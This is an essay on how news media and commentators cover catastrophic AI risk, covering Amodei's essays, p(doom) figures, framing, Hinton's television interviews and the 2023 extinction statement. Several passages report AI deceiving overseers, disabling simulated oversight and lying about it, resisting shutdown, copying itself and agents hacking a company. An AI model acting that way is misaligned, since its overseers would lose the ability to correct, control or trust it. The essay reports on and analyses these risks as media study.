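# How catastrophic AI risk is covered in mainstream news and by political commentators

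## The warning and the ways it reaches a general audience

Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that artificial intelligence causes deaths or loss of human control on a very large scale. Its most extreme form is existential risk, which means human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future. Alan Turing, Norbert Wiener and other founders of computing warned decades ago that people might lose control of machines, but for a long time the idea interested few people outside research institutes and science fiction. Television and newspapers began covering it seriously in 2023. Millions of people first heard of the risk in September 2026, after a researcher named Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic with a public warning.

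Several of the people who warn of catastrophic AI risk run the companies that build the technology. This makes the story awkward to report, since a journalist has to explain both why a system might be dangerous and why the person who calls it dangerous keeps building it.

### Two forms of the warning

The warning takes two forms, that AI systems could escape human control and that people could use AI to do mass harm. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*, an explainer from the week of Coxon's resignation, divides the scenarios this way, as does Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei asked readers to imagine a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", some 50 million minds, each more capable than any Nobel laureate and working far faster than people can. Such a country might have its own aims and the strength to impose them,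 or it might follow orders, like mercenaries, in which case the danger would come from whoever gives the orders. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published that September, Amodei (2026) named both dangers again, along with economic disruption, and concluded that AI companies must improve their models more slowly.

Misuse is the easier form to explain because it involves human attackers and familiar weapons. The new element is that AI could give attackers skills they now lack, such as designing a pathogen or breaking into a power grid. Claims Journal's *AI Doomsday Scenarios Researchers Say Could Put Humanity at Risk* (2026), a reprint of an Associated Press explainer, gives a real, small-scale example. Anthropic reported in September that it had blocked a request for help with research to make the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus progressively more harmful. Such research is hard to police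 partly because it can help vaccine makers as well as attackers. The article also cites researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American policy institute, who concluded in 2025 that AI could not currently cause the use of nuclear weapons because command systems have strict safeguards. They added that this could change if militaries built AI models into the chain of decisions. In RAND's bioweapon scenario, people also oversee and carry out the attack.

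The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of the evidence, defines loss of control as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The argument that this could happen has three steps.

The warning assumes that AI systems will become more capable than people and eventually reach superintelligence, outperforming the best humans at nearly every mental task. People who expect superintelligence soon usually point to recursive self-improvement, in which each AI does the research that makes the next one more capable. Amodei wrote in January that AI already produced much of Anthropic's code, and that within a year or two one generation of AI might build the next by itself.

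The next claim is that such systems will not reliably have the goals their makers intended. Developers train an AI model by rewarding some outputs over others, rather than writing its goals line by line, and what it has learned may show only later. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes two ways for this to go wrong, neither of which requires anyone to build in malice. Developers may reward a poor stand-in for what they want. In one experiment, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that they were right, without making them right more often. The system may also draw the wrong lesson from its training. Researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place, and when they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

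Finally, a capable system with a wrong goal can resist correction. Almost any goal is easier to reach if the system stays switched on, has more resources and keeps people from interfering. Researchers call this instrumental convergence. In 2003, the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the example of an AI that is told to make as many paper clips as possible and ends up turning the Earth into paper clip factories. The AI isn't hostile to people, but they are in the way of its goal. A system could resist correction by deceiving its overseers, disabling monitoring or copying itself to other computers. In laboratory tests, models instructed to reach a goal "at all costs" have disabled simulated oversight mechanisms and then made false statements about it.

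Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI (giving AI systems the goals people intend) and joined the company's board in September 2026, summarized the argument in a post that Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* quoted. He wrote that if people build superintelligence without more robust alignment, he expects them to lose control of it permanently, and then "most people could die."

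Amodei accepts the risk, but he does not think it has been proved. He considers the claim that a trained system will seize power because power helps with most goals to be a vague conceptual argument mistaken for proof. In practice, models pick up many humanlike tendencies from their training text rather than single-mindedly pursuing one narrow goal. But he thinks a weaker version of the argument holds: AI systems behave strangely for many reasons, and some of that behaviour will be both persistent and destructive. People can therefore see danger in a system that is intelligent, autonomous and hard to control without knowing in advance which strange behaviour it will show.

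Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist and now head of the start-up AMI Labs, rejects much more of the warning. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face on their own. LeCun's answer, reported in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026), is that the agents did exactly what people had asked of them, and that the enclosures meant to hold them were "leaky and horribly designed." He may well be right about the enclosures, but this is strange reassurance, because the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists careless deployment, meaning people giving a system the access and opportunity to do harm, among the conditions for losing control. The July incident also makes the report's February description of current systems look outdated. Axios was still citing that description in September as grounds for calm, a few lines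 before mentioning agents that had acted "autonomously and maliciously."

### What a p(doom) figure is

People in this debate often state their p(doom), the probability they assign to AI causing extinction or a comparable catastrophe. It is a personal judgement expressed as a percentage. An engineer can calculate the failure rate of an aircraft part by counting failures among many parts, but there are no past AI catastrophes of this kind to count. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel-winning pioneer of the methods behind current AI, puts his own p(doom) at 10 to 20 percent. In remarks to CNN that Axios quoted, he described everyone who offers such numbers as making a wild guess: "They're just giving you their gut feeling."

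A single probability can also hide how much the person giving it knows. Lohn (2026) illustrates this with a six-sided die in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. A player has seen three of the faces, one with a star and two blank. The evidence that the next roll will show a star has a strength of one in six, because one face is known to have a star. The possibility of a star is four in six, because only two faces are known to be blank. Asked for a probability, the player might reasonably say one in three, based on the faces seen. Lohn divides an expert's opinion the same way, into certainty of catastrophe, certainty of no catastrophe, and ignorance, which add up to one. An expert who says "25 percent" may mean 0.25, 0.75 and 0, and so believe that the evidence settles the odds. An expert whose values are 0.001, 0.003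 and 0.996 would also say 25 percent, since the ratio for and against catastrophe is still one to three, but would be admitting to almost total ignorance.

The word "doom" is also ambiguous. Some people mean literal extinction, others the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control, and the period may be ten years or a hundred. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) further objects that the size of the risk depends on what developers and governments do, so it is unlike a dice roll with fixed odds.

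Rough numbers can still guide a decision. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Gowers (2026) admits to not knowing how worried to be, but reckons that if mathematicians could lower the probability of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point, they would save more than eight million lives in expectation, and that this seems worth some effort.

Experts disagree widely about the risk. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher at the University of Louisville, puts the chance of extinction within a century at 99.9 percent, according to IBTimes UK's *Artificial Intelligence Carries 99.9% Extinction Chance, University Safety Expert Warns* (2026). Axios gives his figure as 99.99 percent. LeCun told Forlini that he was not worried "at all." They may disagree partly because they are picturing different things. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on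 Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, found that AI experts' opinions fall into two clusters, with some seeing AI as a controllable tool and others seeing future AI as an uncontrollable agent. Someone who sees AI as a controllable tool will probably never reach the third step of the argument.

### Routes into general news

Amodei estimates that the argument about power-seeking is at least twenty years old, so it is not news on its own. Editors need an event to report, and such events come about in a handful of ways.

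An opinion article or essay becomes news when its author is important enough. Amodei publishes on his own website, and reporters bring his essays to a wider audience, though they relay only part of what he writes. His January essay listed AI systems with aims of their own first among five dangers and economic disruption fourth, but Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) opened its list of his specific warnings with "massive job loss."

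With an open letter, the event is the list of names. The text has to be short and general enough for hundreds of people to put their names to it, as with the statement on extinction risk that many leading AI scientists signed in May 2023. A resignation has only one name but carries a different sort of weight, because the person gives something up. Coxon's is the obvious case from 2026. There was another that summer: Jacob Tsimerman received a Fields Medal, the most famous prize in mathematics, and immediately announced that he was leaving mathematical research for AI safety. (Fear of extinction was one of his two reasons, Gowers reports. The other was that he saw little future for the kind of mathematics he enjoyed.)

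A book gives journalists a publication date, a title that fits in a headline and an author who is free to give interviews for weeks. One example is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares.

The last route is disclosure by the AI laboratories, which publish accounts of misuse they have blocked and troubling behaviour in their own models. Anthropic's chikungunya report reached newspapers this way. These disclosures contain the most concrete evidence available to a general audience, but they come from companies with a commercial interest in AI. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on an OpenAI advisory council, told the Associated Press that the doomsday arguments are "sci-fi" and that they help the laboratories recruit.

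### The forms the coverage takes

In a reporter's package, a correspondent narrates a recorded report and cuts in sound bites, which are uninterrupted stretches of a person's speech. The correspondent chooses the argument and uses the experts to support it. In *What to make of warnings that AI may pose an existential threat*, a piece for the American public radio programme *All Things Considered*, Brumfiel (2026) examined whether AI could wipe out humanity and, if so, how.

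In a live interview, the guest makes the argument and the host has to judge each claim on the spot. After Anderson Cooper interviewed Coxon on television, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected that Coxon had mixed two kinds of claim. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) trusted Coxon on what laboratory staff believe, since Coxon had worked among them for about three years, but thought that some of his other claims lay outside his expertise. Marcus added that the media too rarely make this distinction. Even a headline has room for a distinction of this kind. A Pittsburgh station included both halves of a Carnegie Mellon professor's opinion in the headline of CBS News' *Risk of AI "going rogue is very real"*, which goes on to call the dire warnings misplaced.

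A panel divides the time among several guests, whom producers often pick because they disagree. A newsmagazine report is longer than a package, so the correspondent can compare several people's arguments. For CBS News' *AI risks*, which *Sunday Morning* broadcast on 27 September 2026, David Pogue talked with Hinton and two other AI experts, Daniel Kokotajlo and Alex Turner, about AI that teaches itself to become smarter. He then asked Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google's AI programme, whether to take the warnings seriously. A sustained interview, usually on a podcast, gives one guest about half an hour or more. That is enough time for the guest to explain all three steps of the loss-of-control argument and for the host to return to the one they found unconvincing.

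Commentators offer their own judgement and need not consult an expert. In the *Chicago Sun-Times* column *Dear AI — so how, exactly, are you going to kill us?*, Steinberg put that question to Google's chatbot Gemini. Gemini replied with the paper-clip scenario, then described an AI that "neutralizes" whoever gets in its way. "Again, how?" Steinberg wrote. The complaint is fair, and Coxon has conceded that specific scenarios are very difficult to convey.

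### Frame, agenda-setting and the Overton window

Every report has a frame, the angle from which someone tells the story, and the frame determines which causes, victims and remedies appear in it. When Amodei's call for a slowdown is framed as a safety story, the cause is a technology that is advancing too fast, the potential victims are everyone, and the remedy is more time. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, framed it as a story about corporate power. In that story, the cause is a race for market share among a few unencumbered companies, with Anthropic in front and preparing to sell shares to the public, and the remedy is to stop entrusting so much power to Amodei. The two frames are compatible, and Karpf quotes with approval Amodei's line about a commercial "race to the bottom." But if a reader saw only one of them, what they worried about would depend on which one it was.

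Agenda-setting is the influence of news on which issues people think are important, rather than on their opinions about those issues. The opinions that caused alarm in September 2026 were not new. Axios pointed out that Hinton, Amodei and Elon Musk had given similar odds before, and that Americans were already souring on AI over jobs, power bills and data centres. If a voter who disliked AI because of power bills now also asks candidates about extinction, that is agenda-setting, whatever answer the voter hopes to hear.

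The Overton window is the range of positions that a politician can voice at a given time without serious political damage. In January Amodei complained that many American policymakers shrugged at AI's dangers and that some denied there were any. By September Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed a ban on superintelligence and was convening senators for a briefing on AI's "extraordinary dangers." Sanders has taken positions that most senators avoid throughout his career, so his proposal is weak evidence that the window has moved. It would be much stronger evidence if a senator in a close race backed the same ban and kept the seat.

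## Geoffrey Hinton on American television, 2023 to 2025

Between 2023 and 2025 Hinton took his warning to a Saturday morning show, a newsmagazine, two public television programmes and a Sunday political talk show. Because the speaker and the warning stayed the same, we can see more easily than usual how the questions and editing shaped the coverage, though Hinton's opinion was also changing, especially in the spring of 2023.

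### The question about wiping out humanity

Brook Silva-Braga of *CBS Saturday Morning* first interviewed Hinton while Hinton was still working at Google. The interview took place on 1 March 2023 at the Vector Institute, an AI research centre in Toronto, according to CBS's description of the video, reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation (2023). CBS released the full conversation and a shorter report on 25 March. Almost 28 minutes into the full recording, Silva-Braga introduced what he called "the most pointed version of the question" and told Hinton he was free to laugh it off. He asked what the chances were "of AI just wiping out humanity" and whether they could put a number on it.

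Hinton did laugh. He said the chance was "somewhere between, um, naught percent and 100 percent," and added, "I think it's not inconceivable. That's all I'll say." But he went on to say that if people were sensible, they would try to develop AI so that it didn't wipe them out. He was worried about "the political system we're in, where it needs everybody to be sensible." A moment earlier he had said that Vladimir Putin would use autonomous lethal weapons right away if he had them, so Hinton probably had leaders like Putin in mind.

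CBS was the first to shorten Hinton's answer. CBS News' *"Godfather Of Artificial Intelligence" Weighs In On The Past And Potential* (2023), an article from the day of the broadcast, asks about the odds of AI "trying to wipe out humanity" and gives "not inconceivable, that's all I'll say" as the whole answer. Silva-Braga hadn't said "trying", which turns a question about an outcome into one about a machine's intentions. RICentral's *Artificial intelligence 'godfather' on AI possibly wiping out humanity*, a reprinted Fox News article, puts "wiping out humanity" in its headline and ends Hinton's quote at the same point. By May, the reported question had changed too. In KSL's *'Godfather of AI' quits Google, says new tools could become 'master manipulators'*, the interviewer asks whether AI "has the potential" to wipe out humanity. "Not inconceivable" means yes in answer to that question, but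 Silva-Braga had asked for a number, and Hinton had used the phrase to avoid giving one.

By contrast, BGR's *AI Pioneer Admits There Is A Small Chance* reported Hinton as saying that the threat "isn't massive." Hinton had not said how large the threat was. His double negative, with no number attached, could suggest either a large or a small risk, and the article omitted the joke about naught and 100 percent, which would have ruled out both readings.

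Cutting the last two sentences did more harm because it removed Hinton's reason for worrying, which is that safety depends on everyone behaving sensibly and some governments will not. Readers could argue with that reason or ask what treaty might help, but the short version tells them only that a famous scientist is worried. CBS's article did keep some of the politics, in a paraphrase about companies and governments gaining too much power. Both it and the Fox article kept Hinton's reassurance that nothing of the kind would happen in the next year or two.

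CBS's report also included a dissenter, Nick Frosst, a former student of Hinton's who co-founded the AI company Cohere. He told Silva-Braga that he didn't think the technology was close to general, humanlike intelligence or would naturally lead to it. The University of Toronto's *Geoffrey Hinton, alumnus Nick Frosst discuss impact and potential of new AI* describes them as two of several experts in the segment.

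### Leaving Google

*The New York Times* reported on 1 May 2023 that Hinton had left Google. Hinton said on Twitter that he wanted to talk about the dangers of AI "without considering how this impacts Google," and that the company had "acted very responsibly," according to DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field*. The next day he told CNN's Jake Tapper that he wanted to "sort of blow the whistle." Korn's headline, *Why the 'Godfather of AI' decided he had to 'blow the whistle'*, omitted "sort of".

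Whistleblowers normally expose something their employer is hiding, and Hinton had nothing like that to expose. When Hari Sreenivasan asked Hinton a week later what he could say now that he couldn't have said a few months before, Hinton replied, "Not much, really." He complained that everybody wanted to "spin the story" as a protest against Google, and said this was "more or less the opposite of the truth."

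That exchange comes from PBS's *Geoffrey Hinton Warns of the "Existential Threat" of AI* (2023), an interview broadcast on 9 May. It ran for nearly 18 minutes, which gave Hinton time to explain why he had changed his mind. For decades he had assumed that AI would improve by becoming more like the brain, but three observations persuaded him that it might already learn better than the brain does. Google's chatbot PaLM could explain why jokes were funny, which had been his private test of understanding. Chatbots run on neural networks, brain-inspired software that learns by strengthening or weakening connections, and they had about a trillion of these connections while a human brain has about 100 trillion. Yet they held thousands of times more common-sense knowledge than any one person.

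Hinton's third observation was that ten thousand copies of one model can each study different material and then share what they have learned by copying their connection strengths, at trillions of bits a second. People have to use sentences, which carry hundreds of bits. He dated this last realisation to "a couple months ago", roughly when Silva-Braga interviewed him. In that interview he said he shared the concern about very intelligent machines "a bit", so the phrase newspapers favour may reflect his opinion just before he became seriously alarmed.

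All this is an argument that machines could become cleverer than people. It does not explain why they would take control, and Sreenivasan never asked. He asked about jobs and rules for fakes, and Hinton repeated a suggestion he had made to Bernie Sanders, that governments should punish unlabelled AI videos as severely as counterfeit money. Hinton then brought the conversation back, saying "that's not the main thing I'm talking about."

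*'Godfather of AI' discusses dangers the developing technologies pose to society* (Bennett and Cuevas) is the transcript of an interview Geoff Bennett did for the *PBS NewsHour* four days earlier. The interview ran for eight and a half minutes, less than half as long, but it includes the missing step, because Bennett asked why an AI would want to manipulate people and whether that would require some form of sentience. Hinton set sentience aside and explained instrumental convergence in about 200 words, without jargon. He said that someone who wants to reach the airport creates a subgoal, such as getting a taxi, and that the most useful subgoal for an AI system is more control. Because it would be much smarter than people and would have read Machiavelli, he said, it might persuade them to hand over power without their realizing what was happening.

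Bennett also asked Hinton about the critics' main objection, that talk of AI takeover distracts from misinformation, fraud and discrimination. Hinton agreed that those mattered and said he wanted to add takeover to the list, partly because it was the one danger on which rival countries might cooperate, as they had over nuclear war. Bennett's two questions clarified the argument more than the extra nine minutes did on the other programme.

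In both interviews, Hinton proposed a remedy milder than his growing reputation suggested. He had refused to sign that March's open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development, which he told Sreenivasan was "completely unrealistic", and he thought AI was too useful in medicine and science for anyone to stop it. He wanted spending on keeping AI under control to rise from about 1 percent of the total to about half.

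None of this appeared in the teaser that opened PBS's *Amanpour and Company*, the programme that carried Sreenivasan's interview. The teaser showed Hinton saying it was possible that humanity is "just a passing phase in the evolution of intelligence." In the interview, the line follows his remark that it would be foolish to be either optimistic or pessimistic. He then compared prediction to looking into fog, where one sees clearly for a hundred yards and then meets a wall. In the transcript he puts the wall at about five years, but PBS's captions to the same clip give the figure as about 100.

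### *60 Minutes*, October 2023

On 8 October 2023 Scott Pelley interviewed Hinton for *60 Minutes*, CBS's Sunday evening newsmagazine. In his introduction, Pelley spoke of both enormous good and a warning that machines could take over. In the transcript, CBS News' *"Godfather of Artificial Intelligence" Geoffrey Hinton on the promise, risks* (2023), which comes from a slightly updated repeat, Pelley puts 21 questions or prompts to Hinton, ten of them about how intelligent or conscious the machines are.

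Pelley first asked Hinton whether humanity knew what it was doing, and Hinton said no. He then asked whether the systems could understand, whether they were intelligent, and whether they had experiences of their own. Hinton said yes to each, and added that they would eventually become conscious. The report then moved to Hinton's early career and to a film of robots that had taught themselves football, which Pelley used to explain how a neural network learns.

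Pelley's best questions came next. When Hinton said that nobody really knows what goes on inside a complicated network, Pelley objected, "It was designed by people." Hinton disagreed. He said people had designed the learning algorithm, which is a bit like designing the principle of evolution, and the algorithm had produced the rest. Pelley asked about systems that write and run their own computer code, and Hinton said they might escape control by modifying themselves this way. Pelley then asked what he would say to someone who thought people could just turn off a malevolent system. Hinton gave his Machiavelli answer, that the system would be very good at talking people out of it.

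The report then turned to Hinton's family. It went on to show one chatbot writing a story and another solving a riddle about house paint, and it described benefits in medical scans and drug design. When Pelley asked about the risks, Hinton named unemployment, and Pelley's narration added fake news, bias and battlefield robots. They discussed AI takeover only near the end of the report. Hinton said people could not afford to get this wrong, Pelley asked why, and Hinton said, "because they might take over."

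Pelley asked, "Why would they want to?", the same question Bennett had asked in May. This time Hinton said that he wasn't predicting it would happen, and that it wasn't clear people could stop the machines "ever wanting to." His answer as aired didn't include the airport and taxi example or any other reason, so viewers heard that machines might want power without hearing why. He may have given a reason that CBS cut, since *60 Minutes* edits its interviews heavily.

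In the transcript, Hinton spends about 125 words on escape, manipulation and takeover, about 50 on health care and 30 on jobs. Weapons come up only in the narration, the second time near the end, when Pelley mentions Hinton's wish for a treaty banning military robots. So loss of control took up more of the report than any other danger, but far less than the question of whether chatbots think.

Other articles emphasized different parts of the broadcast. CBS News' companion article, *The risks and promise of artificial intelligence*, ranked AI takeover first among Hinton's worries and unemployment well below it. It also quoted him recommending "quite a lot of awe" and "a little tiny bit of dread," a remark missing from the broadcast transcript. *Rogue AI will learn to 'manipulate people'* (Hogg, 2023), published in *Fortune* two days after the broadcast, led with Hinton's answer about switching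 AI off.

### Marcus's objections

Gary Marcus, who would later criticise Anderson Cooper's interview with Coxon, thought Pelley had been far too easy on Hinton. In *What was 60 Minutes thinking, in that interview with Geoff Hinton?*, he annotated CBS's transcript as if he had been in the room with them. He found "way too many softballs" and "essentially zero effort to press him on any of his alleged facts," and could not imagine a political interview so soft.

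Pelley's main example was a story by Google's chatbot, Bard. CBS had given Bard six words, "For sale. Baby shoes. Never worn," and Bard wrote a story about a couple who could not conceive. Pelley said he was speechless. Marcus pointed out that the six words are themselves a famous very short story, sometimes attributed to Hemingway, with about 21 million Google results. Marcus overstates his point slightly, because the six words were CBS's prompt and Bard did write the rest. But Bard's training text very probably contained many variations on such a well-known line, and viewers needed to know that before being impressed by the story.

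The point about radiologists is stronger. In 2016 Hinton had said it was "quite obvious that we should stop training radiologists," because AI would soon read scans better. Seven years later, Marcus wrote, machines had replaced none of them. Hinton praised AI's reading of medical images again on *60 Minutes*, and Pelley did not ask about the 2016 prediction. The question was unlikely to offend Hinton, who had already told Sreenivasan in May that progress on scans was "slightly slower than I expected." Pelley also did not challenge an apparent contradiction, when Hinton said that AI systems have experiences in the same sense as people do and then, one question later, that they are probably not conscious.

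"Zero effort" is still unfair. Pelley asked how people could fail to understand a machine they had designed, why they couldn't switch it off and why it would want power, which are the questions a sceptical viewer would ask. But he rarely followed up when an answer fell short.

Marcus is right that the report includes no opposing view. Hinton and Pelley are the only people who speak about AI in it. The narration mentions Yann LeCun as a fellow winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, but not that he dismisses the danger. The programme could easily have found critics, since Marcus himself had been on *60 Minutes*, where he described the output of chatbots as "authoritative bullshit."

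Including Marcus would have changed the report's treatment of catastrophic risk less than he implies. Most of his objections concern whether chatbots understand anything. He agrees with Hinton about the dangers of opaque networks, systems that write their own code, and manipulation ("totally right"). He says he worries much more about people misusing AI than about AI taking over, but can't fully rule out a takeover. Viewers would have seen two scientists disagree about how intelligent the machines were but agree that the stakes were very high. LeCun would have been a better guest for a debate about takeover.

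Developments since then have supported Hinton's side of the dispute over AI's intelligence. He told Pelley that within five years AI might well reason better than people. Marcus, who denied that the systems were intelligent, repeatedly cited basic errors that chatbots made in 2023, such as getting the weights of feathers and bricks wrong. Pelley should have asked about these errors, because they were real and he could not have known how quickly they would become rare.

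### The godfather and the laureate

Marcus also objected to the nickname "godfather." AI as a field dates from a 1956 conference at Dartmouth College, when Hinton was eight, so the nickname gives him credit for other people's work. CBS went further than the nickname when Pelley told viewers that, whether they thought AI would save the world or end it, "you have Geoffrey Hinton to thank."

The label was widespread by then. Producers probably like it because it explains in one word why an elderly computer scientist deserves viewers' attention. It also suggests a story about a creator who repents, though Hinton told Pelley that he had no regrets. In August 2026, the rundown for CNN's *The Lead with Jake Tapper* (2026) advertised a "New Warning from the Godfather of A.I." without naming him.

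Politicians sought Hinton out as quickly as producers did. Three days after news of his departure from Google, *'Godfather of A.I.' says Elon Musk and the White House have asked* (Royle, 2023) reported that Musk and the White House had already sought his advice. Toronto Life's *Rage Against the Machine* adds Senator Jon Ossoff and the office of Senator Chuck Schumer to the list, and reports Hinton's suggestion that the government of Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, consider a universal basic income ("Just don't tell Sunak it's called socialism"). That July, the White House told Hinton about voluntary safety commitments by AI companies, and he says he knew before Congress did. He turned down an invitation to appear before a House committee led by the Republican Jim Jordan because he thought Republicans "want fake news."

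In October 2024 Hinton won the Nobel Prize in Physics. Minutes after hearing the news, he said in an interview for the Nobel Prize's *Geoffrey Hinton* (2024) that he hoped it would make people take his fears more seriously. A year later he was the guest on Jon Stewart's podcast (transcript in The Singju Post, 2025), and that December he talked to Ian Bremmer on public affairs television. GZERO Media (2025), Bremmer's company, mentioned the prize in its announcement and called him a whistleblower. It is hard to credit the prize with this access, which he already had in 2023, but it clearly changed how he was introduced.

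The gentle questions are also hard to blame on the prize, since Pelley asked his a year before Hinton won it. Hinton's reputation before the prize is a likelier cause. Interviewers tended to ask him what he believed and to treat his having built the technology as reason enough to believe him. That is reasonable when he explains how a network learns, but less so when he estimates the odds of a takeover, which laboratory work cannot settle, or when a host asks him what technology executives are thinking. Bennett had shown in a short interview that a host could respect Hinton and still put the critics' case to him.

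### From a wild guess to a projection

Silva-Braga interviewed Hinton again in April 2025, at the Toronto offices of the investment firm Radical Ventures. CBS broadcast the interview on 26 April, according to its listing (CBS, 2025). As in 2023, the network released both an edited report and the full conversation.

CBS News' *"Godfather of AI" Geoffrey Hinton warns AI could take control from humans*, the written version of the edited report, gives Hinton's estimate as a 10 to 20 percent risk that AI eventually takes control. Nolan (2025), in *'Godfather of AI' says AI is like a cute tiger cub*, quotes much more of the passage. Hinton first said that the probability was "very likely more than 1% and very likely less than 99%," and that almost all experts could agree on this. The range was slightly narrower than the one he gave Silva-Braga in 2023. He then said that he was in "the unfortunate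 position of happening to agree with Elon Musk" on 10 to 20 percent, and called the figure a "wild guess."

CBS's article omits both the range and the phrase "wild guess". A few days later, Fox 5 New York's *'Godfather of AI' issues 'dire' warning about future of humanity* (2025) reported that Hinton "projects" a risk of 10 to 20 percent, which implies he had a model. This time editors removed his opinion of how reliable his number was, after removing his refusal to give one in 2023.

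CBS also cut Hinton's call for public action. It quoted his charge that the big companies were lobbying for less regulation when there was hardly any to begin with, but left out the conclusion that follows in Nolan's version, where he says the public has to "put pressure on governments to do something serious about it." This was his only request of the audience. CBS dropped material further from the main theme too, including his prediction that AI with humanlike abilities could arrive within ten years and his admission that he had become more worried about jobs. Techmeme's *Geoffrey Hinton fears AI companies are under-investing in safety research* (2025), a one-sentence summary of the full conversation for people who follow the industry, does not mention takeover. It lists Hinton's complaints about companies, including one that CBS's article omits, that they share model weights, the learned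 numbers that let anyone who has them run a system.

The edited interview still had strengths. CBS kept Hinton's comparison of AI to a tiger cub, a cute animal that people should worry about unless they can be very sure it won't want to kill them when it has grown up. Hinton offered it as the best way to understand the problem "emotionally", and it does convey how someone can be alarmed by a system that is harmless today. CBS also added reporting that was not in the uncut conversation. Hinton had said that AI companies should devote about a third of their computing power to safety research, so CBS asked the companies he had mentioned how much they devoted to it, and none gave a number.

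By the end of the year, hosts were citing the number to Hinton themselves. On 28 December 2025, CNN's *State of the Union* (2025) devoted its whole hour to AI, with Hinton as the first guest. Tapper asked him ten questions, including a good early follow-up about what Hinton meant when he said that AI was getting better at deceiving people. Hinton explained that a system will make plans to deceive anyone it believes is trying to get rid of it. Tapper then asked about a remark by the head of Nvidia.

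Tapper asked directly about takeover only in his ninth question. He mentioned the 10 to 20 percent figure, said it might sound like science fiction to people at home, and asked, "But that's a very real fear of yours, right?" Hinton said yes, and that Musk had similar beliefs. Tapper did not ask where the figure came from, and moved on to predictions for 2026. Bernie Sanders, the next guest, cited Hinton as a godfather of AI and Nobel laureate whose views made the idea of AI running the world "not quite so outrageous". The Daily Beast focused its story on Hinton's remark that President Trump's opposition to regulation was "crazy". The programme had opened with a clip of Hinton saying that "if we can't figure out a solution, we will be toast." The interview that followed did not include that line or any account of what the solution might be.

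## Three claims short enough to quote: a statement, a survey figure and a book title

Editors cut Hinton's answers down to a phrase or a number, but other people who warn about AI have given reporters claims that already fit in a headline. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, did this with a one-sentence statement in May 2023, and Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares did it with the title of their 2025 book. A third claim, that half of AI researchers see a 10 percent chance of catastrophe, comes from a survey question that few people have read in full.

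### Twenty-two words

On 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety published a 22-word statement calling for mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI" to be a global priority alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The statement does not cover how likely extinction is, when it might happen, how AI would cause it or what anyone should do.

Those omissions were deliberate. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, told Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, that the aim was to unite experts who shared a general concern but might disagree about the specific risks and how to prevent them. He did not want "a very large menu of 30 potential interventions", because a long list "dilutes the message." The statement also had a social purpose. Its preamble, more than twice as long as the statement, said that people can find it difficult to voice concern about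 the most severe risks, according to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023). Hendrycks called the letter a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had worried only in private.

More than 350 people signed, including the heads of three leading AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared a Turing Award, also signed, as did Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard textbook on AI. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) also lists scientists who study pandemics, climate change and nuclear technology, along with a former president of Estonia. It notes that no leaders from Meta had signed. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio and was then at Meta, was not among the signatories.

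The open letter of March 2023, which Hinton had refused to sign, called for a pause and drew more than 1,000 signatures, but few from the leading laboratories. By leaving any remedy out of the May sentence, the organisers gained the signatures of those laboratories' chief executives, who could sign it and go on training larger models without contradicting it.

Even a 22-word statement was easy to overstate. It compares priorities, and a small risk can deserve high priority if the potential loss is great enough. But the center's own press release was headlined "Risk of Extinction from AI on Scale with Nuclear War", which compares the sizes of the risks. Roose's opening paragraph similarly describes AI as a societal risk "on a par with" pandemics and nuclear wars.

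The statement did not explain how AI could cause extinction, so reporters also had to supply an explanation. O'Brien, writing for the Associated Press, connected the statement to worries about AI systems "outsmarting humans and running wild." Roose wrote about misinformation, lost jobs and societal disruption, and observed that researchers "sometimes stop short of explaining how that would happen." He took remedies from a separate blog post by Altman and two colleagues, which proposed an international agency modelled on the one that oversees nuclear energy. Breakfast television had less room for detail, and the online summary of Good Morning America's *AI experts warn technology poses ‘risk of extinction’* (2023) describes the signatories as "business leaders and public figures", omitting the scientists, who were best placed to judge the claim.

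The sentence contains no argument, so readers and critics could judge it only by who had signed. Goudarzi (2023), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, asked why companies would keep improving a technology that frightened them so much, given that AI "isn't a natural disaster, like a tsunami." Goudarzi quoted Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, who accused "AI bros" of pointing at a monster to distract everyone from data theft, energy use and biased systems. This is a fair suspicion about chief executives, who risked nothing by signing, but it fits badly for Hinton, who had just given up his job at Google, and for university professors such as Russell. Goudarzi's other argument, that language models only predict text and "aren't very good at innovating", now looks much weaker.

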